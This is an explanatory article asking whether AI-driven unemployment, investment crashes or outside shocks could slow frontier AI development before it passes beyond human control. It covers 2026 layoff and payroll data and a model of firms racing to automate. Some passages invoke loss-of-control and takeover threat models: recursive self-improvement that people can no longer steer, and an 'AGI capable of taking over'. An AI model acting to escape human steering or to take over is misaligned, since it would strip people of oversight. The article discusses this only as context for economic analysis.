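# Could economic disruption slow or stop runaway AI development?

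## How could economic disruption slow AI development?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. To keep improving their models, these frontier developers need chips, electricity and skilled researchers, which they pay for with money from customers and investors. They also need governments and voters to let them continue. Some people think AI will damage the economy so badly, through mass unemployment or a financial collapse, that developers will lose something they need and progress will slow before AI passes beyond human control.

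The argument has four steps: AI disrupts the economy, the disruption reduces something that AI development needs, progress slows, and the slowdown comes while people can still steer the technology.

The case looks strongest if the industry's own predictions are right. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* treats this forecast as a shock without precedent in modern American history. Unemployment on that scale would reduce consumer spending, unsettle investors and anger voters at the same time. The resulting slump could slow AI development without anyone planning it, and without an agreement between rival companies or governments, which have trouble agreeing to slow down together.

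### Runaway AI development

Runaway AI development is AI progress that speeds itself up because AI does more and more of the research, until people can no longer steer it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which then do the same. This loop is now commonly called recursive self-improvement, a term that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies both to a system that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new successor.

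The loop might run fast because copies of an AI model could far outnumber the people who now drive AI progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that the people behind today's biggest AI innovations may number only in the double digits. A developer whose model matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the possible result as years of advances compressed into months or less, though it concedes much uncertainty. The risk of losing control comes from what doesn't speed up as well, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* names safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

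In August 2026, people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), although Anthropic expected its model Claude to automate nearly all AI research and engineering soon. In *Import AI 455*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60 percent chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If he is right, economic disruption would have a little over two years to start slowing AI development.

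### Three kinds of disruption

"Economic disruption" covers at least three different events, and they start from different assumptions about how well AI works.

Displacement is the loss of jobs or paid hours because AI does the tasks. It turns into a type of recession called a displacement slump when AI replaces workers faster than they find other income. Suppose an insurer replaces a thousand claims handlers. The insurer keeps all the savings in wages, but the shops, landlords and restaurants where the handlers spent their pay bear most of the lost sales. Economists call this loss of sales by other firms a demand externality. No single employer has a reason to take those lost sales into account, so each keeps cutting jobs, and aggregate demand (the total spending of households, firms, government and foreign buyers) can fall.

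An investment crash is a sharp fall in AI funding that happens when investors stop expecting a return. This would usually be because models improve too slowly or businesses find too little use for them. A crash could also happen if the technology worked but competition pushed prices too low for developers to recover what they had spent.

An outside shock is a recession, war or financial crisis that AI did not cause but that hits AI development all the same.

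How much reassurance each of these disruptions offers depends on the state of AI when it happens. A displacement slump happens because AI works well and sells. Employers who lay off staff are paying AI companies for the replacement, so developers' income may be rising as the recession begins. An investment crash usually happens when AI has fallen short of its promise, which suggests that progress was not about to run away, so a crash is most likely when runaway development is least likely. An outside shock has no necessary link to how capable AI is at the time, so it could come at the critical moment only by chance.

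The kind of disruption a person has reason to expect thus depends on their view of the labor market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traced the dispute over jobs to disagreements about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how strongly and quickly it will create new work. The camp it calls "alarmed" expects continued jumps in usefulness and almost seamless adoption, so it has grounds to fear a slump caused by job displacement. The "patient" camp expects technical limits, unreliable answers and the difficulty of reorganizing firms to hold adoption back. It has little reason to expect mass layoffs soon, though good reason to wonder whether investors will get their money back. The "excited" camp, which thinks AI will create more opportunities for human labor than it removes, has no obvious grounds to predict either disruption.

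### How the damage would reach developers

Economic disruption could slow AI development most directly by reducing developers' revenue. People who lose their income cancel subscriptions, and firms with falling sales cut their software budgets. A developer that sells to employers who want a smaller payroll is better protected than one that relies on consumers.

Economic disruption could reduce investment in AI by lowering investors' expectations of future sales. Developers and their suppliers spend well ahead of income, above all on capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips). They therefore depend on what investors expect sales to be several years away, and those expectations can fall within a week while current sales are still growing. A short, undated forum post, *economic recession and subsequent reduction in speculative research*, applies this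 to an ordinary recession. It argues that investors would retreat from everything speculative, including work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and that the surviving research would stay closer to what consumers will pay for. The post still concludes that this probably would not delay AGI much.

Political restrictions could slow AI development even without a fall in revenue. Angry voters can push governments to tax AI, reserve certain jobs for people, or impose a data-center moratorium, a legal suspension of building or connecting data centers. In principle, they could win a ban on training larger models. A profitable industry with eager investors is as exposed to these restrictions as a failing one. This matters especially in the displacement slump, because the success that protects developers' sales also makes people angry.

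A war can bypass customers, investors and legislators altogether by destroying the factories that make the chips.

### Use, construction and research

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing the use of existing models, the construction of data centers, or the frontier research that produces more capable models. Only the research bears directly on runaway development, and a cause can slow one of these activities without affecting the others. For example, a law that forbids insurers from having AI settle claims slows use but not research. A moratorium on data centers in one state slows construction there, but an AI developer may build elsewhere or make do with the data centers it has.

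Serving customers and running experiments also compete for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A developer that loses customers in a slump can use the idle chips for research, as long as it can pay for the electricity. Weak sales could therefore give researchers more compute for a while.

Construction matters a great deal to research, but it is only one of two factors. The other is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Multiplied together they give effective compute, a rough measure of what drives AI progress:

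effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If compute and algorithmic efficiency both double in a year, effective compute quadruples. If a crash freezes construction and compute stays flat while researchers still double efficiency, effective compute only doubles, so progress slows but doesn't stop. To stop it, the disruption would also have to halt improvement in algorithms, either by taking away the researchers or by leaving them too little compute to test their ideas.

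### Earlier versions of the argument

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller entered an essay in a contest on when AGI would arrive. He argued that forecasters had focused on technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing, when a moral backlash could cut off both. The first trigger he listed was unemployment, ahead of sexual and violent uses of AI. He expected the early victims to include lawyers, accountants, journalists and programmers, who are educated and politically active and would have plenty of time to organize once out of work. He expected unemployment to provoke a backlash in roughly 5 to 20 years.

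Miller argued that stigma could slow AI development. If the public came to regard AI research as evil, researchers would move to other fields, ethical investors would drop AI companies, and suppliers of chips, banking and legal services would stay away for fear of guilt by association. Laws would follow, as he thought they had followed public horror at chemical weapons and human cloning. This combines the investment and political routes, except that investors leave for moral reasons, even if AI is making money. His mechanism therefore doesn't require a recession, only enough people whom AI has hurt. Readers who replied to him were less doubtful that such a movement would be strong than that it would focus on the right target. One expected the outrage to focus on misuse of narrow AI tools, which is not where most of the danger lies, and to fall short of the global coordination that a slowdown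 would require.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, another entry in the same contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that various events would delay AGI beyond 2043, where AGI meant AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Their estimates were 5 percent for severe depression, 30 percent for war and 30 percent for human regulation. They based the depression figure on one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which implies a chance of 0.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over 20 years, and assumed that half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. The regulation figure was much higher partly because they expected people to feel that their jobs and futures were unsafe. Multiplying out the three estimates gives about a 53 percent chance that at least one of these events causes such a delay, nearly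 all of it from war and regulation.

They also advised readers who expected AGI within 5 or 10 years to cut the figures substantially. At their rate, the chance that a depression begins between late 2026 and the end of 2028, the period in Clark's forecast, is about 1 percent. This rate covers only the kinds of depression that have happened before, so it is no guide to the chance of a slump caused by AI.

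The most detailed account of how economic disruption could slow AI is a fictional scenario, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in April. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and keeps most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war grows into a "Second Great Depression". Investors turn against AI, many smaller companies close, and the leading American developer quadruples its compute in a year, which is less than it had wanted. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own plant so that China cannot use it. The American president then caps the share of chips that the leading developer may use for itself. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build.

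In Yitz's scenario, the depression is an outside shock that slows AI development first through lost investment, then through the physical loss of chips, and finally through political restriction. Job losses and hostility to AI also occur but contribute little to the slowdown. By the end of 2027, frontier research is moving very slowly, but businesses keep adopting existing models, which help the economy recover.

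The stall depends on the chip shortage and on an assumption that gains in algorithmic efficiency also begin to level off. In the story, Chinese researchers believe efficiency could still rise about a hundredfold before it reaches theoretical limits, and AI already triples the speed of their research, yet the gains still slow. Yitz presented the timeline as semi-plausible, not as the most likely future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also found the chip shortage plausible but complained that the story ended too soon. It shows no AGI in 2027 and leaves 2028 and 2029 open.

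The belief that AI would cause an economic collapse reached a mass audience in February 2026. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay, viewed 85 million times on X, in which the AI executive Matt Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the United States. On February 22, a finance newsletter published Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo in which AI wrecks the consumer economy but the AI buildout continues. The Dow Jones fell more than 800 points, or 1.66 percent, the next day. That Thursday, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff by 40 percent and credited AI tools. Its shares rose nearly 14 percent the next day.

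These writers mostly argued that AI would disrupt the economy, not that this disruption would slow AI. Shumer warned about white-collar jobs, and Citrini rejected the idea that falling demand would slow AI. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued in its rebuttal that physical limits on energy and compute would restrain AI's expansion, and that demand for software engineers was up 11 percent on the year. Block's share price is a single case, but it gives some reason to doubt the hope that layoffs will frighten investors away from AI.

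### What has to hold

The argument succeeds only if six conditions all hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be about 12 percent. Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead when it leaves out parallel paths, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned about their own method. Here, different kinds of disruption offer several ways to meet the first two conditions but fewer ways to meet the later ones.

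1. The disruption happens and goes deep. In a displacement slump, for example, job losses must outrun new work, government support and the spending of those who gain from AI.
2. It reaches the frontier developers themselves. The failure of weaker AI companies would not be enough, since their staff, chips and customers could pass to the survivors.
3. Nobody makes up the loss. A government that wants AI for military or economic reasons, or a parent company with large profits from other business, could replace customers and investors who leave.
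4. Frontier research slows, along with use and construction. Better algorithms and idle chips must not fill the gap.
5. The slowdown covers every developer close enough to the frontier to continue alone, including those in other countries.
6. It comes in time and lasts. One gauge of the time remaining is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate; as it grows, AI can carry more of a research project unaided. A commenter under *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* agreed that job losses would turn hostility to AI into a serious political force, and expected this to happen at about the moment when developers were ready to launch the first AGI capable of taking over.

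## How many jobs has AI displaced so far?

AI has not yet displaced enough workers to cause deep economic disruption, the argument's first condition. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). The clearest sign of displacement is that employment among people in their early twenties has fallen behind in jobs that AI can partly do.

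No government agency counts the jobs lost to AI. The evidence comes mainly from the reasons employers give for layoffs and from payroll records.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, collects US employers' announcements of job cuts and the reasons they give. Through October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 of 617,189 cuts, about a fifth, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). They cited it for another 20,992 in November. That brought the year's total of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, as the Russian news agency Prime reported in *Americans have lost more than 200,000 jobs to the introduction of AI* (2026).

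The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. The year before, October alone accounted for 31,039 of the year's 54,836 cuts, a figure that Paoli (2025) reported at the time. AI's capabilities don't rise and fall like this from month to month, so the swings probably reflect when a few large companies announced cuts.

Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the job cuts announced in November, for all reasons, at 75,321. Consumer products makers announced 16,807 of them, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and Ohio, where it is based, had more cuts than any other state. Much of the November total may therefore come from one plan that will take about four years to carry out. CME Group (2026) advises caution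 with Challenger's figures because the count does not separate layoffs due soon from later ones.

The stated reasons are weak evidence too. Nobody verifies them, and companies have a motive to blame AI, since investors may like to hear that a company is automating and dislike hearing that its sales are poor. Block's shares, for example, rose after it credited AI tools for its layoffs. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work, so these layoffs don't show that AI replaced anyone. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI even if the jobs themselves were not.

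One way to judge a company's claim that AI has replaced workers is to look for the tasks AI has taken over. Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). For example, outsiders can check an insurer's report of how many insurance claims AI now settles, but they can't check a statement that mentions only "AI and efficiency".

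The count could also be too low. It misses jobs that employers leave unfilled when someone quits, and work that freelancers lose when clients stop hiring them. So it can't establish how many jobs AI has displaced. It does show that companies outside the technology industry now blame AI too. Andy Challenger said that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI as part of long-term plans, as Inland News Today reported in *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, more than in any other month on record, including those of the 2008 financial crisis.

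Total announced job cuts were nevertheless 41 percent lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, but more than half of the fall came from a 92 percent drop in government cuts.

In a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, employers that used AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). About 11 percent had cut staff in the previous year, and only a fraction of these named AI as a major reason. The survey does not show that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may be quicker to buy it, and a firm that uses AI to take customers from a rival may cause layoffs at the rival.

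### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records avoid the problem of employers' motives. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records through June 2026 from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Their sample covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). They compared employment among workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, where exposure is roughly how much of the work AI can do.

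The researchers found no sign of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19 percent gap measures employment relative to the less exposed group, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups starts at 100 and the less exposed group grows to 110, a 19 percent gap puts the exposed group at about 89. Employment in the exposed group has then fallen by about 11 percent, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the other group. A graduate who takes a hospital job because no software company will hire her widens the gap, since the exposed group has one fewer worker and the less exposed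 group has one more, but she is not unemployed. This may be why Wu, in September 2026, found no spike in graduate unemployment.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Remote work could explain part of it, because many exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, can be done from home. A firm with remote staff may find beginners harder to train, or may prefer to hire abroad, and would then hire fewer young Americans even if AI had no effect. However, the 2025 version of the study found a similar pattern in occupations that are hard to do from home, and the gap kept widening long after the pandemic moved office work into people's homes.

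The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That supports the pattern, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else must have started any decline that began earlier. In software, the most likely cause is the end of a hiring boom. The job site Indeed's index of software postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and recovered to 78.1 by October 2026. If AI alone were responsible, postings should have kept falling as the models improved.

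AI probably explains some of the gap, and more of its recent growth than its start. Employers seem to be shifting their hiring toward experienced people. The job site Indeed and the employer-review site Glassdoor found that postings for senior jobs had risen 19 percent since January 2022, while those for entry-level jobs had fallen about 4 percent. This pattern would make sense if AI can do a beginner's tasks but still needs an experienced person to assign and check them. Experienced workers may lose this protection as models learn to handle longer tasks without help.

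### The labor market as a whole

Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job, yet total employment has grown by about 6 percent since late 2022, and it has also grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers can evidently use AI widely without employers needing far fewer of them, at least at first.

Hiring weakened at the end of 2026. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that the Labor Department lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. After these revisions, the economy had added about 71,000 jobs a month in 2026. That is still far more than the 9,700 a month added in 2025, a slow pace that WPXI's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes to uncertainty over trade policy.

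The unemployment rate is low, but it is less sensitive to weak hiring than it used to be. Retirements and immigration restrictions have reduced the number of people competing for work, and some economists think unemployment could now hold steady even if the economy added almost no jobs. The rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work. AI could therefore reduce hiring for some time before the rate rose.

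Spending can also weaken without layoffs. Economists expected November's hourly pay to be 3 percent higher than a year earlier, the smallest gain in nearly six years, while prices had risen 3.8 percent in the year to October. Pay that buys less reduces aggregate demand, but these figures are not evidence that AI caused the gap between pay and prices.

Company spending on AI is also creating jobs. Spending on US data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. In the first ten months of 2026, factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms added 95,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Data centers account for only part of this, but the combined gain is larger than the 121,401 job cuts that employers blamed on AI over the same months. The jobs that depend on data center construction last only as long as the construction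 continues, so an investment crash would now put many people out of work, including some whose jobs AI cannot do.

### Why forecasts differ

Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment is far above what most economic forecasters expect in the near term. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman Sachs sees no wave of AI layoffs yet and expects larger effects later. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use more AI and partly because of higher interest rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of computer programmers, who write code to others' specifications, will fall 7 percent between 2025 and 2035, while the larger group of software developers, who design the systems, will keep growing.

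Such forecasts differ mostly because of the assumptions that the Carnegie Endowment identified, about capability, adoption and new jobs. Small differences in each multiply. Suppose that AI becomes able to do 20 percent of all jobs within a few years. If employers automate half of those jobs and two-thirds of the displaced workers find new ones, unemployment rises by about 3 percentage points, to around 7 percent. If, with the same technology, employers automate nine-tenths and only a third of the displaced workers find new jobs, unemployment rises by 12 points, to around 16 percent.

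Someone can therefore agree with Amodei about the power of future models and still reject his unemployment forecast, which also requires employers to adopt AI quickly and displaced workers to be slow to find new jobs. The current evidence supports him most on capability, since AI already seems able to do some of the work of junior office staff. It supports him less on adoption, because so few of the employers in the OECD survey had cut staff because of AI. The evidence on new jobs is against him so far, with employment still growing in exposed occupations. But current models can do only some of the tasks in most jobs, so a worker whose employer automates half her tasks can move to the other half. She loses that option if AI learns to do those tasks too, along with the new jobs she might have moved into.

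### The distance to a displacement slump

The US labor force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4 to 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, would take about 10 million more unemployed. Amodei made his forecast in May 2025 with a limit of five years, so unemployment would have to grow by about 250,000 people a month to reach that level by the spring of 2030. In 2026, employers blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 announced job cuts a month, roughly a twentieth of that pace. This comparison understates the gap, because the 250,000 must stay unemployed, while many people laid off today soon find other work.

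The gap among young workers adds more, though still not enough. If, as a rough guess, four million people aged 22 to 25 work in exposed occupations, a gap of 19 percent amounts to a little under a million missing jobs, or about half a percent of the labor force. Many of the people who would have held these jobs are working elsewhere. They also earn less than older colleagues, so their lost pay reduces total spending relatively little.

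Displacement so far is at least ten times too small to cause a slump by itself. It could grow quickly if models improve as fast as developers expect, or if an unrelated recession pushes employers to automate sooner. The most important change to watch for is a gap among experienced workers like the one among young workers. Experienced workers hold most of the jobs and mortgages, so a slump caused by displacement is very unlikely while they keep their pay.

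## Would mass unemployment remove the demand that makes automation profitable?

Mass unemployment would cut firms' sales, but it probably wouldn't stop them from automating. A firm replaces workers because AI does their tasks for less than their wages. That saving remains when customers become poorer, and a firm with falling sales may need it even more.

The fictional memo that Citrini Research published in February 2026 follows this reasoning. In it, companies lay off office workers during 2026, and profits and share prices rise at first. The laid-off workers then spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose sales. To protect their profits, these companies buy more AI and lay off more people, which reduces spending further. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October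 2026.

In the story, the software company ServiceNow goes through the whole loop. It charges customers for each employee who uses its software, so when customers cut 15 percent of their staff, they also cancel 15 percent of their licenses. ServiceNow responds by laying off 15 percent of its own workforce and spending the savings on AI.

Most recessions eventually correct their own cause. Builders who have put up too many houses stop building, interest rates fall, and buyers return. The recession in the memo does not correct itself, because AI keeps getting better and cheaper throughout. Citrini Research described the loop as having "no natural brake". The memo therefore supports only half of the argument that economic disruption would slow AI, because the economy collapses but AI development continues. A company in the memo that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on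 AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs have fallen by 14 percent while its AI spending has quadrupled.

Citrini Research called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The low unemployment of late 2026 doesn't refute it, because unemployment in the scenario hasn't jumped by then either. The scenario's economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, however.

Some of the memo's arithmetic is doubtful, though. In the memo, white-collar workers account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, or spending on things people could do without. If 2 percent of them lost their jobs and stopped all such spending, the total would fall by 1.5 percent, but the memo puts the fall at 3 to 4 percent. The fall would be that large only if the layoffs hit the highest earners hardest or people who still had jobs cut back out of fear. Both happen in the memo's story,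 but neither is certain.

### Why foresight doesn't stop firms

If executives can see that layoffs will shrink their own market, they might hold back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to examine whether they would.

The model has one sector with N identical firms. Each firm starts with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so the saving on each automated task is:

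s = w − c

The firm also pays to integrate AI, and this integration cost rises as the firm moves from easy tasks to harder ones. The number k sets how steeply the cost rises.

Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their lost pay, through new work or government support. Each automated task therefore costs the sector this much in lost sales:

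ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Suppose the wage is 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay, so they lose the other 70 percent. Each automated task then reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35.

A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving of 0.7, but the lost sales fall on every firm in the sector. With ten firms, its own share is only 0.035. It keeps automating until the integration cost of the next task uses up what remains of the saving. If k is 1, the share of tasks it automates is:

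(s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.7 − 0.035)/1 = 66.5 percent

If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full loss of sales and automate much less:

(s − ℓ)/k = (0.7 − 0.35)/1 = 35 percent

The demand externality accounts for the whole difference. Even firms that foresee the loss of demand still automate, because each does best by automating 66.5 percent of its tasks whatever the other nine do. A firm gains by automating if the others hold back, and if they automate too, it loses sales anyway and would be worse off without the savings.

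Racing to automate leaves both firms and workers worse off than coordinating would. Compared with no automation, ten firms acting together would raise their profit by about 0.061 of a wage per task, but acting separately they gain only about 0.012. Workers' total income falls by about 47 percent when the firms act separately and by about 25 percent when they act together.

More competition worsens the race to automate. A firm with no rivals would automate 35 percent of its tasks, since it would bear all the lost sales itself. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5 percent, and if there were a very large number of firms, each would approach 70 percent.

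The model also implies that AI companies can sell more while total spending in the sector falls, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't discuss this. If the sector has 10,000 tasks, the ten firms' payments to AI companies rise from zero to about 2,000 wages, while workers' spending on the sector's products falls by about 2,300 wages. But this result depends on the price of AI. If that price fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the firms would automate 86.5 percent of their tasks but pay AI companies only about 865 wages. A developer could therefore lose revenue in a displacement slump because its product had become too cheap, even as that product replaced more people.

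### When lost sales would stop automation

Lost sales alone stop automation only when each firm's share of them is at least as large as its saving, which requires the number of firms, N, to be no greater than ℓ/s. In the example ℓ/s is 0.5, so even a sector with only one firm would automate. For ten firms to leave every task to people, AI would have to cost at least 96.5 percent of a worker's wage, and AI that expensive would be unlikely to cause mass unemployment.

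Firms do themselves the most harm when AI is only a little cheaper than people. If AI costs 0.8 and takes no effort to integrate, it saves 0.2 per task, while the lost sales are still 0.35. The firms would do best as a group to automate nothing, but each one weighs the saving of 0.2 against only the 0.035 in sales that it loses itself, so it automates everything. Every firm ends up with 0.15 less profit per task than if none had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

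The depth of the slump doesn't change how much the firms automate. In the original example, if a recession elsewhere halved outside customers' spending in the sector, all ten firms would earn less, but each would still automate 66.5 percent of its tasks. This result most weakens the hope that AI will slow itself by impoverishing the customers of the firms that use it.

### Which policies would change the decision

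Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared several policies that might narrow the gap between what firms do and what would serve them best together. Their formulas give these results for the ten firms:

| Policy | Tasks firms automate | Best share for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Firms give workers half their profits | 65.5% | 35% |
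| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 52.5% in the five, 66.5% in the rest | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay instead of 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job, raises the sector's sales by a fixed amount. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever a firm earns. Neither changes whether the saving from automating one more task exceeds the firm's share of the sales lost as a result, so firms automate just as much as before.

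An agreement among firms fails because each firm would gain by breaking it, and rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has given to AI. Firms wouldn't voluntarily share profits with workers either, because in the example, a firm that gave its workers an extra dollar would get back only five cents in sales.

Better support or retraining for displaced workers leads firms to automate slightly more, because the people they lay off can still afford to buy things. Automation then does less damage to demand, so the level of automation that would be best for firms collectively rises closer to the level they actually choose. If displaced workers usually moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate less than would be best for them collectively.

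Only the tax on automated tasks closes the gap completely. It charges each firm for the 0.315 in lost sales that its decision imposes on the other nine. If only one country introduced the tax, it might push automation abroad. The tax would slow the use of AI but not directly slow research into better models, although developers would lose some of the revenue that pays for research.

### What the model leaves out

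Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deliberately kept the model simple and relaxed some of its assumptions later in the paper. The basic version fixes wages, for example, but mass unemployment would normally push them down and make people cheaper to employ. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, firms would automate only about 28 percent of their tasks. Yet workers' total income would fall to 48 percent of its original level, compared with 53 percent under fixed wages. Pay cuts can therefore save jobs while workers' spending still falls, and a further drop in the price of AI would put those jobs at risk again.

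The basic model also assumes that firms' owners spend nothing in the sector. Letting them spend a fifth of their profits there reduces automation only from 66.5 to 65.7 percent. A bigger problem is that the model counts money owners spend in other sectors as lost. When an owner saves on wages and spends the savings in another sector, some other business gains a sale. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-sector model understates the harm, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. They do, but the gains from automation spread to other sectors too. The model gives a good reason to expect firms to automate more than is good for them as a group, but it doesn't establish that total spending in the economy would fall.

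Firms in the model also make only one decision about how much to automate. They stop at 66.5 percent of tasks because the rest are too hard to hand over to AI, so the model doesn't reproduce the endless loop in the memo. For the loop to continue, AI has to improve between rounds of layoffs. If better models halved the difficulty of integration, for instance, the firms would automate everything. Over time, though, some workers who lose their jobs also find new ones and start spending again.

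The model leaves out business failure, which is its most important omission for judging whether a slump would slow AI. Every firm in the model produces as much as before, sells all of it at whatever price buyers will pay, and can lose money without closing. In a real recession, firms that can't sell their usual output produce less. An insurer with 20 percent fewer policies has fewer claims to settle, so it needs less AI as well as fewer people.

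A struggling firm may also be unable to pay for automation. In the example, integration costs come to about 0.22 of a wage per task, slightly more than the firm pays for the AI itself. The firm has to spend much of that money before it sees the savings, and banks lend less in a recession. Some firms would therefore put off automation that would pay for itself, and others would go bankrupt before they could start. Their customers would tend to move to stronger competitors, which could still afford to automate. A slump would probably delay some adoption but would be unlikely to end it.

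In *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, the investment firm Carson Group doubted that the owners of machines would keep investing in them when so many customers had lost their jobs. This is convincing for investment that adds capacity, since firms have little reason to build a second factory for a shrinking market, but less convincing for AI that does existing work more cheaply, which can pay for itself even when sales are flat or falling.

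### Would total spending fall?

Most critics of the memo doubted that AI would reduce total spending. The trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that consumers, businesses, governments or foreign customers have to buy whatever the economy produces. If AI raises output, total spending on that output must rise by the same amount. This is a serious problem for what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, because somebody must be buying that output, perhaps the companies that build data centers.

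Under the accounting rule, total spending can't fall while output rises, but both can fall together, as they do in the memo's recession. The likelihood of such a recession depends on whether the people who gain from AI would spend enough to replace what others stop spending.

The journalist Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, thought people would spend the money AI saves them. He imagined a married couple, both nurses, in the memo's 2028 scenario, where unemployment is 10.2 percent. Like most people, they keep their jobs. AI finds them cheaper insurance and holidays, and saves them 2 to 3 percent of the price of a house because they no longer need a buyer's agent. They spend the savings on longer summer camps for their children or a newer car, which creates work for other people. Barro applied the same reasoning to businesses. If new competitors wipe out a delivery app's profits, the money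 goes to diners, drivers and restaurant owners, who can spend it.

The memo's own figures partly support him. One of its characters loses a $180,000 job as a product manager and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000 a year, so her income falls by $135,000. AI can do her old work for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which saves her former employer $177,600 a year. If whoever receives that saving spends about three-quarters of it, that spending replaces her entire lost income. This is likely if competition turns the saving into lower prices for ordinary households, but wealthy shareholders may spend far less of it.

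Timing also matters, because the product manager loses her salary at once, while lower prices may take years to reach other people. The nurses might also save their extra money if they feared for their own jobs, or if thousands of laid-off office workers began to train as nurses. Barro allowed for the cost of moving people between occupations but considered it small beside the gains from higher productivity. His conclusion could hold for the economy of 2035 but not for that of 2028, when prices and workers may still be adjusting.

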